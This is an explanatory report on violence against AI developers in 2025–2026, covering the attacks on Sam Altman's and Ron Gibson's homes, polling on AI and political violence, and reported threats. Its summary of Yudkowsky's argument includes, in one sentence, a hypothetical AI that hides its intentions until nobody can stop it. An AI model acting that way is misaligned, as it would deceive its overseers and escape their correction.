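# Violence against AI developers: public opinion, the case against individual attacks, and the record of organised and unorganised violence

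## The dispute and its terms

In April 2026 two attacks in the United States hit the homes of people associated with artificial intelligence (AI), injuring no one. On 6 April someone fired about 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had backed a data centre (a warehouse of the computers that AI runs on) in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Prosecutors allege that on 10 April a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He denies the charges, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

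The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the danger that the attackers fear from AI is real, whether violence against the people who build it could reduce that danger, and whether such violence is morally justified. People who fear that AI will kill humanity can still conclude that a firebomb would not slow the industry down, and those who find that fear absurd can also assess whether it would. Much of the argument since April has confused the three questions, partly because people use the same few words for very different acts.

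### What people fear

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The best-known argument linking the two comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for decades. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), published three days after the attack on Altman's home, summarises it. To build a modern AI, engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person. They do not design the system piece by piece, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do next. Engineers usually learn to control a new kind of machine by watching it fail. Yudkowsky argues that they may not get a second try with a machine much smarter than its makers, because it could hide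 its intentions until nobody can stop it.

He does not claim that today's systems are deadly on that scale. He worries that capabilities are rising fast, and that an AI good enough at improving AI could set off a cascade of further improvements. Others share his concern, and hundreds of academics have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. But the danger has not been established. A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, judged the central thesis of Yudkowsky's latest book unproven and dependent on open questions.

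Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. They expect it to take their jobs, or they object to the electricity and water that data centres use. In Gibson's district, the opposition came from Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that had already lived with industrial pollution. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that residents also complained about wealth, writing on Gibson's social media page that he was a "traitor" lobbying for a "billionaire vanity project". Power prices had become contentious enough in Indiana that the governor promised in January that companies, not households, would pay for the new demand.

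Different things would relieve these fears. A resident who worries about noise or her electricity bill gets what she wants if the data centre is built somewhere else. That doesn't help a person who fears superintelligence, because he believes a system built in another country would kill him too. An act could therefore conceivably "work" for one grievance and be useless for the other, and nobody should assume that the two April attacks shared a motive. The three-word note at Gibson's door did not mention extinction. Wu (2026), in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, reported on the day of the shooting that police had released no details of a suspect or a motive.

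### The parties

One side of the dispute is the AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are competing to build more capable systems. Not all of their leaders dismiss the fears about AI. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as quoted in SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

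AI safety advocates are people and groups who want governments to regulate, slow or stop AI development because of its dangers. Yudkowsky co-founded one of the oldest of these groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He wants a binding worldwide shutdown and has little patience for weaker measures, as The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* shows.

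Two protest groups with similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI, hold most of the marches. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and it permits only lawful protest. Its separate American counterpart, PauseAI US, makes volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Stop AI, which dates from 2024, wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI and practises civil disobedience, in which members break laws openly but without violence. Stop AI's two founders used to belong to PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. They had disagreed about whether to break the law.

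Some critics hold that talk of extinction itself drives vulnerable people to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, is the most persistent of them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar charge in a post that called the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" out of control. The Straits Times quoted the post in *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*.

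### Four kinds of action

Four kinds of action keep turning up in this debate, and each needs its own name.

*Individual violence*, or unorganised violence, is an attack that one person or a few people plan and carry out with no organisation behind them. On what the authorities have alleged so far, the attack on Altman's home is an example. The attacker need not have acted entirely alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. Even if she helped, the attack would still count as individual violence unless a group with a programme was behind them both. The Straits Times found no claim of affiliation with any shared organisation in either April attack.

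*Organised non-state violence* is violence by a group with members, a strategy and repeated actions. The standard example involving technology is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Guerrilla armies and underground bombing networks also belong in this category. Such a group is larger than a lone attacker, and it can also make a demand and offer to stop once the demand is met. A lone attacker in prison cannot make that offer, because he is already unable to attack and cannot speak for anyone who copies him.

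*Organised political action* covers lobbying, elections, lawsuits, lawful protest and nonviolent civil disobedience, when people undertake them together. Opponents of data centres, for example, have packed town halls in several states and pressed for moratoriums. Wu noted that on the day of the Indianapolis shooting, members of Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most data centres in the state until November 2027. Civil disobedience belongs in this category because it is nonviolent, even though it breaks the law. Stop AI is willing to break the law but intends to remain peaceful. When it announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for October 2024, one of its organisers wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the group refused to work with any activist whose plans were not peaceful.

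*Lawful force* is coercion by a state under published rules, which people can know in advance and avoid by obeying. Yudkowsky's example is taxes. Police with guns ultimately enforce tax law, but a citizen who pays never meets them. He grants that such laws can be unjust, but he sets lawful force apart because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn. In a smaller case from the AI protests, a judge ordered Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, to keep off OpenAI's premises. He could have avoided jail by staying away, but in December 2025 he went to the county jail for allegedly going back.

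MIRI's draft treaty also falls under lawful force. It would have governments gather the specialised chips that large AIs need into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky says openly that such a treaty involves force. In a 2023 article for TIME, he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### Where "organised" misleads

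States, guerrilla armies and PauseAI are all organisations, so someone who says that "organised action works" may mean a treaty, a revolution or a petition drive. We can learn little about the other two from evidence for any one of these, and even less about a single attack by someone who answers to no group.

Replies to Yudkowsky's essay used organised violence as evidence about individual attacks. He had written that unlawful violence could not prevent the destruction of the world, and that outbursts by individuals would only hurt the cause. Readers answered with Parliament's war against Charles I, the American Revolution, the founding of the Soviet Union and the Weathermen, an American militant group that bombed buildings in the 1970s. Some of those movements got what they wanted, but all of them had leaders and members who acted together over years, and several raised armies, so they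 are evidence about organised non-state violence. One reader, who had reviewed the research on protest, noticed this and remarked that the firebombing looked much more like a protest than an uprising. That comparison is also loose, because studies of violent protest mostly deal with crowds.

People who favour nonviolence make the same mistake in the other direction. Stop AI's proposal for a ban relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. The group reads it as showing that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as armed ones, and that campaigns involving 3.5% of the population very rarely fail. The research compares mass movements with each other and includes no lone attackers. Most of those movements tried to bring down a government, which is a different goal from banning a technology. Stop AI partly admits these limits, writing that the 3.5% figure is "only meant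 to show the power of peaceful protest", but it still plans to reach 3.5%.

A third mistake is to confuse lawful force with individual violence. Some of Yudkowsky's opponents have turned his sentence about airstrikes into a call for "bombing datacenters", as though he had asked his readers to do it. He proposed a treaty that governments would enforce, openly and after warnings. There are serious objections to that treaty, beginning with the risk that enforcing it starts a war, but even someone who thinks it reckless can see that it doesn't tell individuals to commit violence.

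The line between organised and unorganised violence is not always clear. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told The Straits Times that "lone wolf" is a poor description of attackers who are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". He is right that few people decide to commit such an act without drawing on other people's ideas. An online forum can give a person a grievance and an audience for it. But that is still far from organised violence, in which members of a group plan attacks together and keep carrying them out. Lubrano also warned, in Goldman's article, against conflating groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want regulation or a pause.

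### Does damage to property count?

Stop AI counts damage to property as violence and rules it out. PauseAI forbids all law-breaking, so it hardly needs to decide whether property damage is violence. Its code of conduct for protesters is stricter than most in treating verbal aggression as a breach of nonviolence. Stop the Money Pipeline, a climate campaign, prohibits both physical violence towards any person and destroying property, but in separate rules, which suggests that its organisers see them as different things.

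Lawyers disagree as well, and in the Altman case the disagreement affects how long the suspect could spend in prison. The bottle struck a gate, which burned briefly until security staff put the fire out. Deputy public defender Diamond Ward called this a property crime at best, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), and accused prosecutors of inflating vandalism into attempted murder. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a targeted attack on Altman, and her office charged the suspect with trying to kill both him and a security guard. For the same fire, federal prosecutors charged him with damage and destruction of property by means of explosives. The state charges carry up to life in prison, and the federal property charge carries up to 20 years. Nobody disputes that the visible damage was to a gate, but the lawyers disagree about what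 the person who threw the bottle meant to happen. No verdict had settled that by July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported a preliminary hearing set for 19 August.

A decent argument for the narrow meaning is that English has no other everyday word for hurting people, and a word that covers both a stabbing and a smashed window blurs a moral difference. The argument for the wide meaning is more practical. Fire spreads, and an arsonist cannot be sure that an office is empty at night. Owners and guards may defend a building by force, so an attack on property can turn into a fight between people. Most of the public will also see a movement that burns something down as violent, whatever definition it prefers. Even the wide meaning has limits, since few people would call graffiti violent.

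The Indianapolis shooting is hard to describe using the narrow meaning of violence. Bullets went through Gibson's front door and stopped a few steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays, while both of them were at home. The wide meaning works better, provided that anyone who uses it also says what the attacker aimed at. The narrow meaning would also exclude the Luddites' machine-breaking from the history of violence against technology.

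## What surveys show about attitudes to AI and to violence

Pollsters who ask about AI in quite different ways agree that Americans have a low opinion of it. The share of Americans who approve of violence against the people who build AI is much less certain, because it is probably small and ordinary survey errors can be just as large.

### Concern about AI

The longest run of comparable figures comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington. It asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of six surveys. The latest surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The last two columns of the table show the share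 "more concerned" in two age groups and come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
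| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since. A change in the question's wording after 2021 can't explain the rise, because Pew was already using the new wording in December 2022, when the answers were much the same as in 2021.

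Since 2023, concern about AI has risen from 31% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 used to be the least worried and now worry about as much as anyone. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a single figure could be off by several points, but the rise among adults under 30 is far too large to be noise. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports a similar shift in a survey of Generation Z by Gallup, another large American pollster, in which excitement fell from 36% to 22% and anger rose from 22% to 31%.

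Other pollsters have found that negative views of AI are still rising among Americans as a whole. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that the share with negative views in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Pew's question may miss the later part of this change, because someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times.

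The share of Americans who say they view AI positively depends heavily on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. When Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one. Ipsos offered no middle answer in its poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, and 42% called AI good for society, while 57% called it bad. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. Strong views were also mostly negative, with 17% telling Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

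Americans are less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In the same Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted on 9–13 October 2026, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots, so many of the people who say AI is bad for society must use it themselves.

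### Jobs, extinction and regulation

Pew has asked twice whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. In each year, only 5% expected more jobs.

Fear of extinction is also widespread, though how widespread depends on the question. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". By Roser's account, 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat. Roser concludes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is a generous reading, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. A month later Ipsos asked a stricter question by having people rate the risk, and 33% called the risk of human extinction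 high. About twice as many (65%) said the same of AI eliminating many jobs, and 73% of AI hacking secure computer systems. So about a third of Americans, at least when a pollster raises it, share the fear that prosecutors attribute to the man accused of attacking Altman's home.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an Ipsos poll, two-thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans, said that the federal government was not doing enough. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found that 68% said the government had done "too little", unchanged since the spring, while opposition to a nearby data centre had risen by 12 points in four months. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that American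 companies would develop it responsibly. In the Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

None of these questions measures support for a pause, which is what PauseAI wants. The nearest substitute is a question about speed. In Pew's February survey, about two-thirds of people said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, more than 70% said too fast. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly may still not want to stop it, especially if a pollster adds that China might not stop.

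Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most subjects. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap on severity, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Republicans now have more confidence than Democrats in federal regulation of AI. In 2024, when a Democrat was in the White House, the reverse was true. Since then, the share with little or no confidence has fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Much of that change looks like a response to the president rather than to AI.

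### Outside the United States

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries covered by Pew's 2025 research, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). A Public First poll in 15 large countries found a similar pattern in support for building more data centres. Support was lowest in the United States, at 26%, and about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, but reached 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026) reported these figures from the Financial Times.

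The second poll was only about data centres, and a Nigerian may welcome those for the investment without having any view on superintelligence. But together the results suggest that a movement against AI would find fewer recruits in some of the countries where the industry could expand.

### Polls about violence

No pollster seems to have asked the public about the firebomb attack on Altman's home, or about violence against AI executives or data centres in general. The closest is Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults on 21–23 April, less than two weeks after the attack. It reports that 28% had an unfavourable view of Altman, 18% had a favourable one, and 31% did not know who he was.

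YouGov asked 1,115 adult citizens about political violence in general on 27–30 April, a few days after a gunman opened fire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. Between 2% and 23% supported some form of violence, depending on the question. The table, from YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), compares the same respondents' answers to different questions.

| What YouGov asked about | Share agreeing |
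|---|---|
| Might take up arms against the government in certain circumstances (respondents who named themselves) | 2% |
| Threatening violence against political opponents is appropriate | 4% |
| Would ever personally resort to violence to hold the government or politicians accountable | 5% |
| At times, assassinating political officials would be justified to protect the country from radical extremists | 11% |
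| Citizens' violence to hold the government or politicians accountable can sometimes be justified | 13% |
| At times, physical violence would be justified to protect the country from radical extremists | 19% |
| At times, taking up arms against the government would be justified to protect the country from radical extremists | 23% |

On these figures, nearly three times as many Americans accept assassinating officials as accept threatening opponents. The wording of the questions probably explains the gap, since hardly anyone can think assassination is more acceptable than threats. The assassination question begins "Are there times when" and specifies a good cause, so respondents can imagine killing a tyrant as a last resort. The question about threats concerns ordinary political opponents, and 89% call such threats inappropriate.

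Surveys of young people produce the most alarming headlines. The Harvard Youth Poll (2025) found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 29 accepted political violence in at least one of several listed circumstances, but only 10% accepted it in three or more. The most widely accepted circumstance, at 28%, was a government violating individual rights, and respondents who chose it may have been thinking of the American Revolution.

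After police arrested Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, Emerson College polled people about the killing. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) reports that 41% of respondents aged 18 to 29 called it acceptable or somewhat acceptable. This suggests that support for violence does not always disappear when a pollster names a real victim. But the figure covers one age group in one poll, and many Americans blame the health insurance industry for refusing to pay for their care, so it can't substitute for a poll about AI executives.

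### Why the figures run high

Political scientists have argued about these numbers for years. The best-known critique is *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, which Sean Westwood and three colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2022. They ran four survey experiments that asked people whether they supported specific violent acts they had read about, and checked who was paying attention, for example with a simple factual question about the story. The median estimate of support in earlier research was 18.5%. Their own median, after accounting for inattentive answers, was 2.9%, and nearly everybody wanted the attackers charged with a crime.

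Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose earlier surveys had found higher support, replied in the same journal. They defended a broader approach, arguing that support for violence is conditional. Some people who reject it today would accept it under other circumstances, and a question about a single act would not identify them. That is a fair point about what might happen in a worse political crisis, but the narrower question is a better guide to what the public thinks of a firebomb thrown at a particular man's house.

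Vague wording can inflate reported support for violence. In a September 2025 YouGov poll reported by The Washington Times (2025), 18% of liberals and 7% of conservatives justified violence for political goals, but about 70% of both justified it in self-defence. A question that mentions only "violence" therefore picks up some people who are thinking of self-defence. Gallup notes that many respondents do not have the most extreme cases in mind, and that far fewer accept assault or murder when the question names them. "Force" is even vaguer. Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, asked people whether "the use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office", following the phrasing of surveys that had reported high support. A respondent could agree while imagining marshals removing a president who had lost an election and refused to leave.

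In September 2025, Kennedy also put two of YouGov's questions to 502 Americans and had an AI interviewer ask them to explain their answers (Kennedy 2025, *Support for Violence in the U.S.*). *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, the Ohio State institute behind the work, reports that far fewer people endorsed violence than in recent polls. The results are preliminary, and some people may have backed down because explaining a violent opinion is embarrassing. Still, an opinion that someone abandons after one follow-up question was probably weakly held.

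Careless answers can inflate survey estimates of support for violence when few people sincerely support it. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no question about whether an attack was justified, and 2% of them click at random to finish sooner. About 10 of those 20 people will click "yes". If 1% of the other 980 sincerely approve, they add about 10 more. The pollster then reports 2% support, double the true figure.

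In general, if a share *r* of the sample answers at random and a share *p* of the rest sincerely say yes, the pollster will record

(1 − *r*) × *p* + *r*/2.

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 10%, the poll shows 5.9%, nearly six times the true figure. Random answers barely affect a question on which opinion is divided. If 55% sincerely think AI does more harm than good and 2% answer at random, the poll shows 54.9%. We can therefore trust polls on AI much more than polls on violence, even when the same company runs both. A bigger sample does not help, because false supporters increase in proportion to it. If 2% answer at random, there would be about 10 false supporters among 1,000 people and 100 among 10,000.

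Careless answers can badly distort polls that let volunteers sign up. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov also relies on volunteers, and the 2% of its respondents who said they might take up arms were only about 22 people, few enough that careless clicking could account for all of them.

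Surveys can also undercount people who are considering violence, since they have good reason not to tell a survey company. When YouGov asked people whether they would ever resort to violence themselves, 14% were not sure and 5% preferred not to say. Some of them may have been hiding a yes. Nobody has a good way to count them, but treating all 19% as secret supporters would be odd, since most could just be wary of the question.

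### Approving posts

Some people online approved of the attack on Altman's home. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reported for CNN that one user of X had called the suspect and Mangione "heroes" and that several others had called the attack "justified". She also quoted a Reddit user who wrote that such episodes would become much more common if the push for AI continued. Someone could make that prediction with dread, although it reads like approval when quoted alongside the other comments.

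The Soufan Center, a New York research group that studies terrorism, looked at more posts, using both automated collection and manual reading of anti-AI content. Its report *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes a "limited but notable" volume of support for the attacker, similar in kind to the messages that followed Thompson's killing but far smaller in number. The report found that a small but growing number of comments were violent, and that the most common threat was sabotage of data centres. The group published no counts, so outsiders can't check how small the number is or how fast it is growing.

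Even if the posts were counted, they would be weaker evidence of public opinion than a poor poll, which at least tries to reach people who wouldn't volunteer a view. People choose whether to post, the angriest have the most reason to, and one user can post many times. The Soufan Center also began with content that was already hostile to AI, a sensible way to spot threats but no basis for estimating what the public thinks. Some of the cheering is surely joking or posturing, although a lonely reader looking for permission may not be able to tell.

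The posts show that an attacker can find an audience. The same group studied reactions to Thompson's killing and to the attack on Altman's home, and the response to the attack on Altman's home was much weaker. That might reflect less sympathy for the cause, but it might equally be because Thompson died and nobody was hurt at Altman's house, or because so many Americans have never heard of Altman.

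### From dislike to attack

Far more people dislike AI than would approve of an attack over it, and far fewer still would commit one. In October 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. If approval of specific violent acts is near the 2.9% that Westwood and his colleagues found for partisan violence, at most about one in twenty of those people would approve of an attack over AI. Even 1% of American adults would be more than two million people, but two attacks made the news in April. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, points to the same contrast in Indianapolis, where many residents spoke out against the data centre and one person fired a gun.

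An attacker who believes that he acts for the majority is mistaken. Most of the country shares his complaint about AI, but almost nobody supports violence. The surveys also give reason not to treat everyone who fears AI as a potential attacker, since that would include more than half of American adults. Surveys can't identify the few who are dangerous. About two-thirds of the public already supports regulation, far more than most campaigns start with. A violent campaign could put that support at risk if, as some experiments suggest, violence turns people against a cause.

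## Attacks and threats over AI, 2025–2026

Violence over AI in the United States in 2025 and 2026 consisted of the two April attacks and a larger number of threats. By late October 2026, no court had convicted anyone of either attack. News reports often group other events with these, but for several of them nobody has shown that opposition to AI was the motive.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay indoors. The company had information that a former member of Stop AI wanted to hurt its staff, WIRED reported in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. No attack followed. According to Stop AI, the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and the group alerted the police and the AI companies because it feared he might get a weapon.

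Most of the evidence in this case is what other people said about the man, and no court has tested it. OpenAI clearly took the warning seriously, but that doesn't prove he had planned anything.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

On 1 April 2026 Indianapolis's Metropolitan Development Commission approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Ron Gibson's district. Five days later, shortly before 1 a.m., someone fired the 13 shots at his front door while he and his son slept. Police called the attack targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. More than six months later they had not arrested anyone, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine.

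The note and the timing make opposition to the data centre the obvious motive, but it is unclear which of the residents' objections the attacker shared, if any. Abrams writes as though the attacker were one of Gibson's constituents. That is plausible, but police haven't named anyone, and the attacker could be from elsewhere.

### The firebomb in San Francisco

The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama is much better documented, although most of the documents come from the prosecution. He was 20, lived with his parents in a Houston suburb and worked part-time at a pizzeria. The federal complaint, summarised in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed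 that they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that he threw the bottle at about 4 a.m. on 10 April and left on foot. Less than an hour later, they say, he reached OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found kerosene and incendiary devices. The complaint includes surveillance images from both places.

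Police found a document bearing his name. According to the complaint, it called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, admitted an attempt on the chief executive's life and asked others to join in. He allegedly emailed a version to staff at his former college the same day. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) adds that the document warned of human extinction. He had posted about 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum over two years, and the group said none contained an explicit call to violence.

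If the document is his, his motive is on record, unlike the Indianapolis motive. It would show that he feared extinction and hoped other people would continue what he started. This would still be individual violence, because asking strangers to join a movement doesn't create one.

### The charges and the defence

Besides the two counts of attempted murder, California has charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The penalties on the state charges start at 19 years. He also faces two federal charges. Destroying property by means of explosives has a mandatory minimum of five years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law can be a firebomb, carries up to ten.

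None of these is a terrorism charge. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports left out this condition, which made his statement sound like a finding.

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. The judge kept him in custody and, as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported, delayed his arraignment by three weeks at his lawyers' request. He pleaded not guilty in May. AP reported that the judge also granted a request for a mental health evaluation.

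In April his lawyers said that he was on the autism spectrum and had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had only recently begun to have mental health problems. By July his attorney, Diamond Ward, was saying that he had been in acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, at the time of the attack and that he was receiving treatment. Autism and psychosis are different conditions, and the defence has not publicly suggested that autism caused the attack.

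ABC7 San Francisco reported that the court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion. Diversion lets a California judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, and dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. The next step was the August preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. In late October Exame still reported not-guilty pleas to the state and federal charges, and mentioned no trial.

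Ward attributes what he did to the crisis "and not any desire to harm". The FBI's Matt Cobo called the attack planned and targeted. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a person in a psychotic state can still book a journey and write out his reasons. A diagnosis wouldn't by itself disprove an intent to kill. A court would have to decide what he intended that morning. As of May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home, which is relevant to that question.

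### The shot two days later

At about 3 a.m. on 12 April, a passenger in a car fired one shot near Altman's home. Police traced the car by its number plate, detained two people in their twenties and seized three guns. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) presented this as a second attack arising from hostility to OpenAI. Barr wrote in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (2026) that gunfire had struck the house.

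The police record doesn't support the headline. Officers booked the two on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly, rather than California's more serious offence of shooting at an occupied home. Neither report gives a motive or any sign that the two knew or cared who lived there. Evidence of a grievance may still emerge, but until it does, this incident doesn't belong in a count of attacks over AI.

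### Threats

Threats are harder to count than attacks, because companies receive many of them privately. In July Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to real security incidents. Five days later The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit and credible threats were still only a fraction of the online content opposing data centres. The reports are compatible, since threats can grow quickly while peaceful complaints grow just as fast.

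Three later cases began with messages to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. On 14 August a San Francisco man allegedly wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The company banned his account and told the police four days later. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) reports this second-hand, crediting a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained. Police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. If the account is accurate, this is the most serious known threat against an AI executive since April, but no motive is on record.

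In September Anthropic reported a Florida woman for allegedly threatening to shoot up a sheriff's office, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She told deputies that she had been using Claude as a diary. Her case is sometimes listed with the others because it also involves Claude, but the alleged threat was not against an AI developer.

The South Korean case drew worldwide coverage but turned out to be trivial. On 24 November a man in his forties told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed the messages to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police, and on 2 December officers searched his home near Seoul with a tactical unit standing by. They found nothing dangerous. He said he had been joking because the chatbot's answers annoyed him. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reported that police had closed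 the case. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* said that police had ended the operation at his home but were still considering whether he could face charges. One difficulty is that he made the threat to a chatbot rather than in public.

All three cases became known because Anthropic reported what its users had typed. If someone had written the same words in a notebook, they would never have been recorded. An increase in such cases could therefore mean that more people are making threats, or only that the company is reporting more of them.

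### Cases that writers add to the list

Attackers have damaged far more machines than homes. By early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI-assisted number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety, an American company. The Washington Examiner's *They’re firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cites a lower figure from The Guardian, at least 33 apparent anti-surveillance actions in 23 states, but this counts actions rather than cameras, and one action can destroy several cameras. The article also describes a political candidate who faces four felony vandalism charges over damage to cameras, but notes that his motive is unknown. People who destroy these cameras mostly seem to object to being watched, and might object just as much to cameras without AI.

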